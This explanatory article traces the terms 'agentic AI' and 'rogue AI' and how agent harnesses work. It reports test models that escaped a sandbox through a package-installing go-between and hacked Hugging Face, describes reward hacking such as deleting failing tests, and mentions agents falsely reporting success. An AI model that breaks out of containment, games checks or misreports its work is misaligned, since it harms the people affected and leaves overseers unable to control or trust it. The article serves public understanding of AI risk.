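# "Agentic AI" and "rogue AI": what the two terms mean, where they come from and how they shape the public view of risk

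## Background: language models, chat models and two words in the news

"Agentic AI" is the public name for artificial intelligence systems that work towards a goal over many steps and act through other software. "Rogue AI" is a name for systems that act outside the limits people set for them. Both terms have a history in research, and dangerous machines have been a subject of science fiction for decades. The two terms appeared together in everyday news in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within a day, some reporters wrote that the software had "gone rogue", while experts interviewed by other reporters said it had not. They mostly agreed about the events, but to understand their disagreement, a reader needs to know roughly what this software is and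 how companies test it.

### From predicting text to holding a conversation

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers call the pieces tokens, and most of them are short words or parts of longer ones. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may run to a hundred thousand or more, and nearly all of the probability lands on "Paris". To get a longer text, a simple program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the lengthened text. A whole essay comes out this way, one piece at a time. In symbols, the probability of a text of n tokens is a product of such predictions:

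P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

The model learns to make these predictions from text, not from hand-written rules. Developers start with a very large set of adjustable numbers and run the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. Wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that came next, an automatic procedure shifts the numbers slightly so that the probability would have been higher. Predicting well across that much text takes more than knowing grammar. The next line of a proof, for instance, is hard to guess without in some sense following the proof. So "it only predicts text" is a poor guide to what the system can do, although it describes the mechanism correctly. The New Indian Express, in an explainer for general readers, calls the large language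 model "basically the brain of AI". That is a fair description of where the ability sits, though the model is idle between requests.

A model fresh from this training is awkward to talk to. Someone who types in a question may get more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train the model further, in a stage called post-training. They give it written examples in which a user asks something and an assistant replies well, so that a useful reply becomes the likely continuation. Then they have the model produce many replies, score them, and adjust its numbers to make high-scoring replies more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. Some scores are based on which replies people preferred when comparing them. Others come from automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Developers also use post-training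 to make the model refuse certain requests, such as for help breaking into a computer. The result is a chat model, a language model trained to converse that answers one message at a time.

The score is an imperfect measure of what the developers want, and training strengthens whatever raises it. If a reply that only looks correct scores as well as one that is correct, training does not favour the correct one.

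On its own, a chat model only produces text for someone to read. It can write a letter cancelling a hotel booking or a program that would wipe a hard disk, but nothing happens until a person sends the letter or runs the program. The New Indian Express says more cautiously that a model inside a chat interface has "limited ability to affect the outside world". That caution is right, because people act on bad advice, and fraudsters send messages that a model wrote for them. But in each case a person has to act on the text, and others can question, stop or prosecute that person.

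That person is no longer needed once an ordinary program carries out the model's output, such as a search or a payment, and returns the result to the model for the next step. Many commercial chat products now do some of this, if only to search the web, so a chat model without such a program is more a point of comparison than something people buy.

### Tests, closed environments and what developers mean by alignment

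An evaluation is an organised test of a model, with a set of tasks, a way of running the model on them and a rule for scoring the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets testers compare models. Some evaluations measure how useful a model is, and others measure how dangerous it could be. The test behind the July news measured danger. In its public account, OpenAI (2026) says it tested models' hacking ability by prompting them to attempt advanced attacks on software. It wanted to find the upper limit of that ability, so it used models with weakened refusals and left out the classifiers, the filters that block high-risk hacking activity in its public products.

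Testing a model with its refusals and filters switched off is not reckless in itself. A model that declines every question in a hacking exam scores zero whether or not it could have answered, so the company learns nothing about its abilities. In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, Nolan (2026) also stressed that OpenAI had switched the limits off on purpose. The drawback is that safety then depends on the barriers around the test alone.

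Developers call those walls a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a system under test away from outside networks and files. Hiru News' *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched unprecedented cyber attack* quotes Gina Neff, who heads a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, telling BBC radio that sandboxes ought to be "secure environments" in which testers can find out what a model is able to do. The same report mistakenly uses "sandbox" for the test itself. The two are separate, because a test can be well designed even if its sandbox is not secure, and vice versa.

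Few sandboxes are completely sealed, because the tasks inside them need things from outside. OpenAI called its environment "highly isolated" but left a narrow opening by letting the models install software packages through an internal go-between program that fetched and stored copies. The word "sandboxed" in a news report is therefore weak reassurance until the reader knows what could pass in and out.

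Alignment concerns the model, not its surroundings. The Indian Express explains it as the question of whether developers can make a system reliably pursue the objectives they intend. Nolan explains misalignment as behaviour that the *user* did not intend. The two definitions can conflict. If a would-be burglar asks a chat model how to pick a particular lock and it refuses, the model does what its developer wants but not what the user wants. The field uses the term in both senses, so misalignment is best defined broadly, as a mismatch between what a system actually pursues and what its developers or users want.

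The Indian Express' *Did OpenAI's AI agents go 'rogue'?* (2026) separates a capability failure, in which a system cannot complete its task, from an alignment failure, in which it completes the task in a way that conflicts with human expectations. For example, a model asked to repair a program that fails its tests shows a capability failure if it cannot find the fault, and an alignment failure if it deletes the tests so that nothing fails. "Expectations" is slightly too broad, because a repair that is cleverer than anyone expected still gives people what they wanted. Greater ability fixes capability failures but may well make alignment failures worse, because a more capable system can find more ways round a task.

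Researchers call the deletion of the tests reward hacking, which is the kind of behavior one would fear from training on scores. It can happen without ill will. The New Indian Express gives an office example in which a system told to cut a company's computing costs might shut down machines that people still need, if its permissions allowed it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor whom Nolan interviewed, said researchers worry more about a model that pretends to pursue its assigned goal while pursuing a different one. He saw no sign of that in the July case. Reward hacking and this kind of pretense both count as misalignment, although they call for very different levels of alarm, and a reader who sees the word in a headline cannot tell which one the writer means.

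Some people who work on AI safety put containment ahead of alignment. The Indian Express describes this approach, which is common among security specialists. It assumes that a system will misbehave and tries to prevent harm through sandboxes, limits on passwords and network access, monitoring, and a way to switch the system off. Alignment and containment are separate defences, so when both fail in the same incident, observers can accurately describe it as either misbehaviour by the model or a failure of containment.

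### Two words that describe and also judge

That summer, IT Brew, a trade publication for computer staff, used both words in the opening sentence of its article *Should IT pros worry about rogue AI agents?* The sentence begins "Rogue AI agents are attracting a lot of buzz" and ends by reporting that experts suggest stricter oversight of security controls can help organisations "face down their agentic fears".

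Strictly, "agentic" describes a kind of system, one that carries out steps instead of only answering, so a fear cannot be agentic. IT Brew applies the word to the mood of the people who have to manage the software, but a few lines later uses it in the strict sense, in a passage on company policies for agentic AI. The looser use in the opening sentence is harmless and even rather funny, but it shows how easily a technical adjective takes on a second meaning.

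Many everyday words both describe and judge. "Junk food" means food with a lot of sugar and fat and little else in it, and it also expresses the speaker's disapproval. A laboratory can check only the description. A purely descriptive term sorts things by features that anyone with the evidence can look for, while a public label also suggests how worried to be and whom to blame. Using a word that does both is not dishonest, but readers may take proof of the description as proof of the judgement.

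The gap is clearer with "rogue". In *Why OpenAI's rogue agent has the tech world worried*, written for the *Financial Express*, Raj explains that people use the term because the system took an unintended path to its goal. Das and Aryan (2026), in *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*, write of an agent that "operates outside its organisational mandate". An investigator can check either claim by comparing the software's instructions and permissions with the record of what it did. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, takes the word to suggest that the system rebelled or became malicious. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told him, "It's not gone rogue." Raj also writes that the system did not decide to rebel, so Raj and Woodward agree on the facts but disagree about whether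 to use a word that suggests rebellion.

Those overtones affect how frightened readers are. AP's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026) opens by comparing the event to science fiction. Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) leaves "rogue" out of its headline without losing any facts, but its first line still has the agent breaking "free of constraints", so leaving out one word does not make a report neutral. "Agentic" can also alarm readers. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI models went rogue and hacked another company* calls the event an "agentic cyberattack" and describes it as notable because no human directed it. The same article reports a suspicion that such claims serve to raise the perceived value of the models, so the word may impress investors as well as alarm security managers.

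In business, the worry has practical effects, or is at least credited with them. Under a headline about fear of rogue agents, Das and Aryan report that firms are limiting the autonomy of their systems. They cite a survey of 500 large companies by Infosys and HfS Research, in which almost 60 per cent said that their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks. The reasons given in the survey, however, were poor governance, poor access to data, unclear accountability and weak cybersecurity.

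AP wrote that OpenAI "blamed rogue AI models", and WNYC used the same verb in its title, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Three other headlines attribute the phrase "went rogue" to the company: Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026), Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) and Cameron's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026). Cameron cites the company's blog post as the source, but the word "rogue" does not occur in that post. OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test, and it promised to strengthen its own containment and monitoring. The paraphrase is defensible if "rogue" means only "out of bounds", but a reader who takes the word to mean rebellious will believe that the company accused its software of rebelling.

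Others put the fault for the same event elsewhere. In Hiru News, Neff said that OpenAI had not made its sandbox secure enough. Raj Ananthanpillai, the head of an identity-verification company, told IT Brew that such incidents were "purely governance and operational failure". He has a business interest in that diagnosis, and "purely" leaves out the model's own part, but he does place responsibility on people who could have acted differently. The Indian Express notes that calling an agent "rogue" changes who seems responsible. It quotes the lawyer and anthropologist Petra Molnar, who thinks that companies switch descriptions as it suits them, calling a system autonomous and surprising when the harm is spectacular but a mere tool in the wrong hands when the harm is mundane. OpenAI's July post only partly fits her account, since the company stressed how unprecedented the event was but also promised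 to repair its own controls. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, kept some distance from the word "rogue" by putting it in quotation marks when he asked OpenAI to publish the record of what the agents had done, The Indian Express reported.

The words "agentic" and "rogue" are best kept in quotation marks until their meanings are settled. What makes a system agentic, and is it a matter of degree? What must a system do to count as rogue, and does it matter how much harm follows or whether there was anything like an intention behind it? The answers bear on whether people who learn of these events through the two words come away with a more or less accurate idea of the danger.

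## From "agent" to "agentic AI": the history of the words

Computer scientists were already arguing about the word "agent" in the early 1990s. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) surveyed the field in *Intelligent agents*, when one consultancy expected agent technology to be worth about $3.5 billion worldwide by 2000. They repeated the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed people who built agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed the rest of artificial intelligence. Wooldridge and Jennings thought the lack of an agreed definition might not matter as long as people kept building useful software. But they warned that unless researchers discussed the question, "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to abuse and misuse.

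### What researchers in the 1990s meant by an agent

Their own answer had a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, an agent is a computer system with four properties. It works without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions (autonomy). It exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people (social ability). It detects changes in its surroundings and responds in good time (reactivity). It takes the initiative to pursue a goal (pro-activeness). In the strong version, designers also describe or build the system using concepts normally applied to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation.

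Other definitions were broader. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in a textbook that about 200 colleges and universities used in 1995, defined an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab included goals in her definition. She wrote that agents "inhabit some complex dynamic environment" and act in it on their own to carry out the tasks people designed them for.

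Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared these and several other definitions and suspected that each came from the examples its author had in mind. They also noted that "agent" can mean someone who acts or, more narrowly, someone who acts for another person with permission. They chose to define the more general meaning because it includes the other. Their agent is a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and by acting affects what it will sense later. The phrase "its own agenda" is more modest than it sounds, because they allowed that the goals of software agents come from a designer.

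A thermostat meets all of these conditions. It measures the temperature of a room and switches the heater on, which changes the next reading, and it does this for years to keep the room at the temperature set on the dial. Franklin and Graesser accepted that a thermostat is therefore an agent, and that a bacterium is one too.

Franklin and Graesser did not count a payroll program as an agent. It takes in hours and rates of pay and produces payslips, but the payslips do not normally change what it reads the next time, and it stops after each run until someone starts it again. It could still be an agent under the textbook definition. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent.

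A chess program is an agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition while it plays a game, because it pursues a win and each move it makes helps determine the position it reads next. If the same program is given a single puzzle from a newspaper, it prints the best move and stops, so it is no longer an agent by that definition, even though its code is the same. Franklin and Graesser made a similar point about spell checkers. One that runs on request is typically not an agent, while one that monitors typing and makes corrections along the way might be. On this view, whether a program is an agent depends on how people run it and what they connect it to, so it can't be determined from the program alone.

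| Definition | Thermostat | Payroll program | Chess program during a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Agent | Agent, if input counts as sensing and output as acting | Agent |
| Maes | Doubtful: a heated room is hardly "complex" | Unclear | Doubtful: the board changes only when someone moves |
| Franklin and Graesser | Agent | Not an agent | Agent |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak version | Not an agent: no messages to others, no initiative | Not an agent: no initiative | Mostly, though swapping moves is a thin kind of social ability |

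### The thermostat problem

Researchers can accept that a thermostat counts as an agent. Russell and Norvig wrote that they meant the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. For that purpose, it helps if the same analysis of sensing and acting works for both a thermostat and a robot.

The public needs the word for a different purpose. People who hear that their bank uses agents want to know whether software might move their money without anyone checking. If "agent" covers thermostats, they can't tell, because any bank with a thermostat uses agents. A law on agents would also have to exempt the thermostats in most heated buildings. Franklin and Graesser themselves called their class "too large to be useful as is" and suggested adding requirements, such as the ability to learn, for particular purposes.

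The strong version in Wooldridge and Jennings's survey also excludes the thermostat, but for a different reason. They cited the agent researcher Yoav Shoham, who observed that one can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description is consistent with everything the switch does, but it is useless because we already have a simpler one in terms of wires and contacts. Wooldridge and Jennings concluded that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires talk of beliefs and desires. This definition excludes the switch and, for anyone who knows how it works, the thermostat.

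It also makes whether a machine is an agent depend on who is describing it. An engineer who fully understands the machine might not need to talk about its beliefs, while a customer who finds it baffling would, so the machine would be an agent only for the customer. This does little to improve a term that is supposed to help the public.

The remaining option is to treat being an agent as a matter of degree. Franklin and Graesser came close to this when they put humans at the "high end" of being an agent and the thermostat at the low end. The low end could include harmful things too. Their taxonomy of software agents had a branch for computer viruses, and they noted that a user might be unable to recall an agent that moves around the internet.

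### Two opposite meanings in psychology

The adjective "agentic" came into AI from outside computing, and in psychology it had two nearly opposite meanings. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because a man in a laboratory coat told them to. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram contrasted autonomy with an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible for what they do.

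The psychologist Albert Bandura, who studied how people learn and motivate themselves, used "agentic" to describe the capacity to direct one's own life. An agentic person, in this sense, acts on purpose and takes the initiative instead of only reacting to events. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, credits Bandura's *Social Foundations of Thought and Action* (1986) with making the word popular among academics.

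The AI industry adopted a meaning close to Bandura's. Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reported that the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster listed "agentic" as a slang or trending term for being able to accomplish results "with autonomy". A person in Milgram's agentic state has given up that autonomy. In June of that year, University of Richmond's *Word of the Week! Agentic* (2025) called the word too new for the *Oxford English Dictionary*, although Milgram had used it in his book about half a century earlier.

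Bandura's meaning alone is slightly misleading when applied to software. A system that books a flight for a customer chooses its own steps, as Bandura's agentic person would, but the customer sets the goal, and in that respect the system is more like Milgram's obedient volunteer. Readers who know only Bandura's meaning may think agentic software also sets its own goals, but the ordinary technical use of the word does not imply that.

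### Research papers and a craze in 2023

Researchers were calling AI systems "agentic" well before the word reached advertisements. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (February 2023), Chan, Salganik and colleagues used "agency" for the property, "agent" for the role and "agentic" as the adjective, with "agentic system" as shorthand. They treated agency as a matter of degree and listed features that increase it, such as how directly a system affects the world. They chose such a loaded word to draw attention to the ways in which machine-learning systems escape full control, in response to some scholars' view that the people who design software control what it does. They insisted that using the word did not reduce those people's responsibility.

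Far more people learned of the idea through AutoGPT, a free program that the developer Toran Bruce Richards released at the end of March 2023. A user typed in a goal, and the program used OpenAI's GPT-4 model to draw up tasks and attempt them one after another. Within weeks it was among the most popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It often got stuck repeating steps and didn't finish the job, but it showed a large audience that a language model could do more than chat.

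von Csefalvay, in *What I talk about when I talk about agentic AI*, a practitioner's history of the period, gives the credit to less famous work. He singles out ReAct, a method by Shunyu Yao and colleagues that combines a model's written reasoning with actions, and a blog post in which the researcher Lilian Weng described the parts that such an agent would need. He also counts a post of his own among the earliest, so his list is not a neutral one.

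By the end of 2023, OpenAI had used the exact phrase in the title of a paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. A footnote applies the term retroactively to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, as part of an earlier generation of agentic AI that did not explicitly reason through language. In OpenAI's usage, then, agentic AI could include a chess program and had existed before 2023, though it had changed since.

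### Did Andrew Ng coin "agentic AI"?

Many people credit the phrase "agentic AI" to Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start the Google Brain research project and now runs the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. He gave an early account of it in the opening letter of *Apple's Gen AI Strategy, Stability's Copyright-Clear Audio Generator, International Safety Agreements* (June 2024), an issue of his newsletter *The Batch*.

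Ng wrote that people in machine learning had always welcomed newcomers and even counted methods from the early 1800s as part of their field. He contrasted them with statistics departments, which about twenty years earlier had said that machine learning was not really statistics. He thought this was one reason why machine learning grew up mostly in computer science departments, and he did not want people who built agents to repeat the statisticians' mistake. After sitting through discussions about whether particular systems were agents, he proposed treating systems as "agent-like to different degrees". Unlike the noun, the adjective "agentic" did not require people to classify each system as an agent or not.

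He thought a model prompted once was clearly not an agent, and that a system clearly was one if it took high-level instructions, made a plan, used tools and worked through many rounds of processing. Systems in between could be more or less agentic, and he saw no need to argue over whether they counted as agents.

The letter is also good evidence that Ng did not invent the word "agentic". He observed that both technical and non-technical people said "agent" but that "mainly only technical people" said "agentic", so others were already using it. The letter does not contain the phrase "agentic AI". Ng wrote of agentic systems and agentic workflows, as he had in the newsletter that spring, when *One Agent For Many Worlds, Cross-Species Cell Embeddings, U.S. Deploys AI Targeting* referred back to his four design patterns for such workflows. By then both Chan and colleagues' article and OpenAI's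 paper had been public for months.

Later accounts gave Ng more credit, and some were his own. VentureBeat's *From Models to Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that he told a conference in 2025 that he "came out and started using the word 'agentic AI'" to end the debate. In Salesforce's *Andrew Ng on Building with AI*, Silvio Savarese, the software company's chief scientist, told Ng that he had "helped coin the term". In Masters of Scale's *Andrew Ng on winning the AI race*, DJ Patil, a former chief data scientist of the US government, introduced him as the man who really came up with "agentic". Ng did not correct him, but then described promoting the word, saying he had "kind of ran a campaign" to get more people to adopt it.

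Fast Company wrote that Ng "popularized" the term in 2024, and the dates support that, though he had help. Seventeen days after his June letter, a trade-press analysis, SiliconANGLE's *Gen AI is passé. Enter the age of agentic AI* (2024), already referred to "early discussions around agentic AI". Ng's campaign may have contributed to those discussions, but the timing cannot show how much.

### Vendors, a trend list and agent washing

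In the same letter, Ng said he was more likely to read an article if it contained the word "agentic", because the author probably understood the technology and was less likely to be writing "marketing fluff". He qualified his remark about who used the word with "(for now!)", which proved justified. In *State of Agents with Andrew Ng*, a 2025 conference conversation, he recalled that marketers had picked up the term around the middle of the previous summer and started "sticking that sticker everywhere". He told the Masters of Scale audience that the marketers had also helped the movement take off.

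Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, promoted the term further. EarlyTerms' *Agentic AI*, a page on a website about new vocabulary, says that Gartner put agentic AI first among its strategic technology trends for 2025, in a list dated 21 October 2024. The page dates the term's origin to that day, which is plainly too late, though many managers may well have first heard it then. In December 2024, Google presented its Gemini 2.0 model as one for an agentic era. According to the Jamaica Gleaner, Google searches for "agentic" rose from near obscurity to a peak in the autumn of 2025. The newspaper says the word's meaning now "depends on who's selling it".

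Gartner (2025) warned in a June press release about "agent washing", in which vendors rename existing products without giving them substantial agentic capabilities. Its examples were chatbots, AI assistants and robotic process automation, which is software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes. Suppose a shop's website asks customers to choose between "return" and "exchange" and then prints a label. Calling this a "returns agent" would not make it agentic, because a programmer wrote every branch in advance. An agentic version would read a complaint in the customer's own words, look up the order, find that the parcel never arrived and open a claim with the courier, without a programmer having specified those steps.

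Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of agentic AI vendors were real, or about one in fifteen if there were as few as 2,000. It also predicted that companies would cancel over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) reported Gartner's figures alongside the news that companies such as Salesforce and Oracle were investing billions in agents.

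These figures deserve some caution. The release gives no criteria for "real" and does not name the 130. The 40 per cent is a forecast, and a company might cancel a project that uses a genuine agent. The only poll in the release covers 3,412 people who attended a Gartner webinar, which is not a representative sample of businesses. It asked about spending, and 19 per cent said that their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI, while 42 per cent said that it had invested conservatively. Gartner was not sceptical about the technology itself, and predicted in the same release that agentic AI would make at least 15 per cent of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024.

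That October Gartner (2025) published a survey of people who run marketing technology. Of those testing or using AI agents, 45 per cent said vendors' agents fell short of the business performance they had been led to expect. This is evidence of overselling, but not necessarily of agent washing, since a real agent can also perform poorly.

Ng's scale makes agent washing harder to call out. On his account, a fixed series of three prompts is already slightly agentic, so a vendor who sells one as "agentic" is telling the truth. Ng accepted this. In the 2025 conversation he said that many of the business opportunities he saw were "fairly linear workflows", in which software takes over the work of someone who reads a form, searches the web, checks a database and copies the result into another form. The scale settled a dispute among engineers, who could inspect one another's systems, but customers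 cannot do this and would have benefited from a clear line between agentic and non-agentic products.

Sources also differ on whether the scale measures how many steps a system takes or whether it acts on a person's behalf. When Patil asked Ng what "agentic" meant, Ng gave the example of writing an essay. Instead of having the model write from the first word to the last in one go, the user has it make an outline, do some research, write a draft and then criticise the draft. This takes many steps, but it changes nothing in the world beyond producing an essay. The Jamaica Gleaner instead explained to the public that chatbots are "all talk and no action", while agents do things on a person's behalf. For readers who want to know about risk, action matters much more than the number of steps, but they can't tell from the word alone which of the two a seller means.

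### An old idea under a new name?

The excitement was a little galling for people who had worked on agents since the 1990s. Botti, who belongs to that research community, complains that "agentic AI" is often a buzzword for what the field has long called intelligent agents, and "multiagentic AI" for multi-agent systems, in which several agents cooperate or compete. The field had standards for exchanging messages between agents from different makers by 1996, and it has had a joint conference since 2002. In the industry commentary *What agentic AI actually is*, Simms traces the idea back to the 1970s and says that "agent" is now turning into "pure noise", which is almost word for word what Wooldridge and Jennings had feared.

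Botti is concerned about more than credit. His colleagues spent decades studying how software agents can negotiate, divide up work and decide which other agents to trust. He worries that developers who believe agents began with ChatGPT will not look for those results and will repeat old mistakes.

The reply is that language models changed what agents can do. Wooldridge and Jennings opened their survey with an imagined assistant that learns from an email that a conference has accepted its owner's paper. Without prompting, it searches several databases and summarises the cheapest ways to get there. They were careful not to claim that such a thing was "just around the corner". In 1995 the field had a definition of an agent but not yet an assistant like this one. Programmers of that period generally had to spell out in a formal language what an agent could know, say and do. A language model accepts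 a request in plain English and can write commands for software that nobody adapted for it. OpenAI's footnote about Deep Blue points to this difference, which was recent. Von Csefalvay recalls that, before ReAct, most people working with language models were concentrating on getting the right words out of them.

Botti calls the new agents promising and wants developers to build them on the older research. He is right that "agentic" relabels a known idea, but a new name is defensible because the new systems can do things that their predecessors could not. Going back to the established term would not help the public much anyway, because it is broad enough to include a thermostat, which is Botti's first example of an agent.

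### "AI agent" and "agentic AI"

Some writers have tried to give the two phrases different meanings. Botti reports that technical blogs and articles use "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" for a wider framework in which several agents operate. For example, a program that sorts a company's incoming email would be an AI agent. Agentic AI would be an arrangement in which one agent sorts the email, another drafts replies and a third checks the drafts against company policy.

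The distinction is real, but the multi-agent researchers already had a name for the larger arrangement, and the distinction doesn't match Ng's use of "agentic". In his letter, collaboration between several agents is only one of four design patterns for agentic systems, alongside reflection, tool use and planning, so a single agent can be fully agentic.

Usage in 2026 mostly ignores the distinction. PwC's recorded panel discussion *What is the architecture behind agentic AI?* (2026) describes what lies behind "autonomous and semi-autonomous AI agents". A research paper from June, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), refers to the same tools as "agentic systems" in its title and "software agents" in its subtitle. Two titles are a small sample, but the July news coverage was no stricter. TechSpot reported an "agentic cyberattack", while other outlets wrote about "rogue agents"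 in their coverage of the same event.

Bent (2025) has proposed that researchers standardise their terms. That may work within a technical field, but newspapers and sales departments would not be bound by the standard. For now, "agentic AI" in a headline means roughly "AI agents", and a reader cannot tell from it whether the story involves one program or several hundred.

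## What separates an agentic system from a chat model

Each AI agent consists mainly of a language model and an ordinary program that connects the model to other software. Engineers call that program the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it as the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools and "produces effects outside the model itself".

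Even with a harness, the model only outputs text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own".

### The agent loop

The harness first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will continue. The prompt contains the user's goal, standing instructions and a list of tools, which are pieces of software that the harness can run, such as a web search or a calendar. The list gives each tool's name, its purpose and the information it needs. A weather service, for example, might require a latitude and a longitude.

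The model then predicts the next tokens as usual. These may form an ordinary message or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies the information it needs. The harness recognises the format, runs the software and adds the result to the end of the prompt. It then sends the prompt back to the model, which produces another tool call or a message. The loop normally ends when the model produces a message with no tool call in it. Developers often add other stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of rounds, to keep a stuck system from running indefinitely.

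*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows an example through Codex, the programming agent that Bolin helps build at OpenAI. A user asks for a diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The model's first tool call is a command to print that file. The model has nothing to base a diagram on until the harness runs the command on the user's computer and pastes the file's contents into the prompt. Bolin points out that the main output of such a system is often the code it writes or edits on the machine, while the closing message just marks the end of the work.

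The pattern is older than these products. In ReAct (2022), Yao and colleagues had a model write a thought, then an action such as a Wikipedia search, and then read the result before writing the next thought. They did this mainly by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, whereas developers now train models to produce tool calls. *Agent Harness*, a page on an anonymous engineering wiki, still calls the whole cycle the "ReAct loop".

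### One request in both designs

Suppose a passenger types "Move my Thursday flight to Friday" to a chat model without tools. The model has no access to the booking, so it can only reply with text. A good reply explains how to find the booking on the airline's website and what fee to look out for, or drafts a request to customer service. The flight changes only if the passenger acts on the reply, and they can still decide against it after seeing the fee.

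In an agentic system, the harness sends the model the same sentence, along with three tools (find_booking, search_flights and change_booking) and an instruction to ask before spending money.

| Round | Output of the model | What the harness does | Change in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool call: find_booking, Thursday | Fetches the booking record and adds it to the prompt | None |
| 2 | Tool call: search_flights, same route, Friday | Adds the results: 9.40 (full), 11.15 (£35 fee), 18.30 (no fee) | None |
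| 3 | A question: 11.15 for £35, or 18.30 for nothing? | Shows the question and waits; adds the passenger's answer, 11.15 | None |
| 4 | Tool call: change_booking, to the 11.15 flight | Sends the change and the payment to the airline; adds the confirmation | The airline moves the passenger to Friday and charges £35 |
| 5 | A message that the flight is now on Friday at 11.15 | Shows the message; the loop ends | None |

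Strictly, the loop stops at round 3, because the model produces a message without a tool call, and restarts when the passenger answers. The tool call in round 4 is the same kind of text as those in rounds 1 and 2. It rebooks the passenger on another flight only because the harness passes it to software that can change bookings.

The message in round 5 is less reliable than it looks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome of a flight-booking task as whether a reservation exists in the database, so a closing message that the flight is booked does not settle the matter. If the airline rejects the change in round 4 and the model still reports success, the passenger will turn up on Friday without a seat. Anyone who wants to know what an agentic system did should check the airline's records and the harness's log of tool calls before relying on the system's own account.

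### Tools, memory and repeated steps

Tools are the most visible difference between the two designs, but they vary a lot. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates data tools, which fetch information, from action tools, which do things like send emails or update records. Two of the three tools in the flight example only fetch data. The guide advises developers to rate each tool's risk by whether it can only read data, whether its effects can be reversed, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. By those criteria, search_flights is low-risk, while change_booking is riskier because moving the passenger back might cost another fee. Even data tools carry some risk, because a search sends words to someone else's computer.

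Agentic systems and chat models handle memory similarly, in that the model itself retains nothing between requests. Bolin explains that Codex resends the whole conversation every time, including all earlier tool calls and their results. Chat programs also have to supply the earlier messages so that the model can follow the conversation. A chat history contains mostly what the user and the model wrote, while an agentic system's history also contains information from outside the conversation. An agentic system may also leave behind files and altered records that affect its later steps.

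A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and hundreds of tool calls may exceed the limit. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, points out that when text is shortened to suit the task, nothing ensures that a safety rule is kept if it has not come up yet. Suppose the passenger wrote at the start, "Never book me on a night flight", and the next two hundred steps were about hotels. If the summary leaves the rule out, the system may later break it with no sign of defiance in the record, which matters for the later discussion of "rogue" systems.

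An agentic system also works in a loop, using each result to choose the next step. In the flight example, it drops the 9.40 flight after finding that it is full. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* stresses that agents need such information from their environment at every step to assess their progress. A chat user can do something similar by trying the advice and reporting back, but only at human speed and while seeing every step, whereas an agentic system can take hundreds of steps before anyone looks.

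### Who decides, and with what authority

The programmer supplied the tools, but the model's output determined which one to use at each step of the sequence in the table. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip. When the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent might identify that it doesn't have the limit and ask whether it should look up the expenses policy before trying again. A fixed program would report an error unless someone had foreseen the problem.

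The same freedom produces solutions that nobody planned for. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy it had to apply in a flight-booking test. The model failed the test as written. Anthropic thought the solution was better for the user, though an airline might object to it.

An agentic system may be able to do things it has no authority to do. To change the flight, the harness needs access to the passenger's account, and that access may also let it cancel the return journey, which the passenger never authorised. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, uses "mandate" for what an agent is allowed to do on someone's behalf, and adds that the person can revoke it. The password gives the harness access to the whole account and does not limit it to that mandate.

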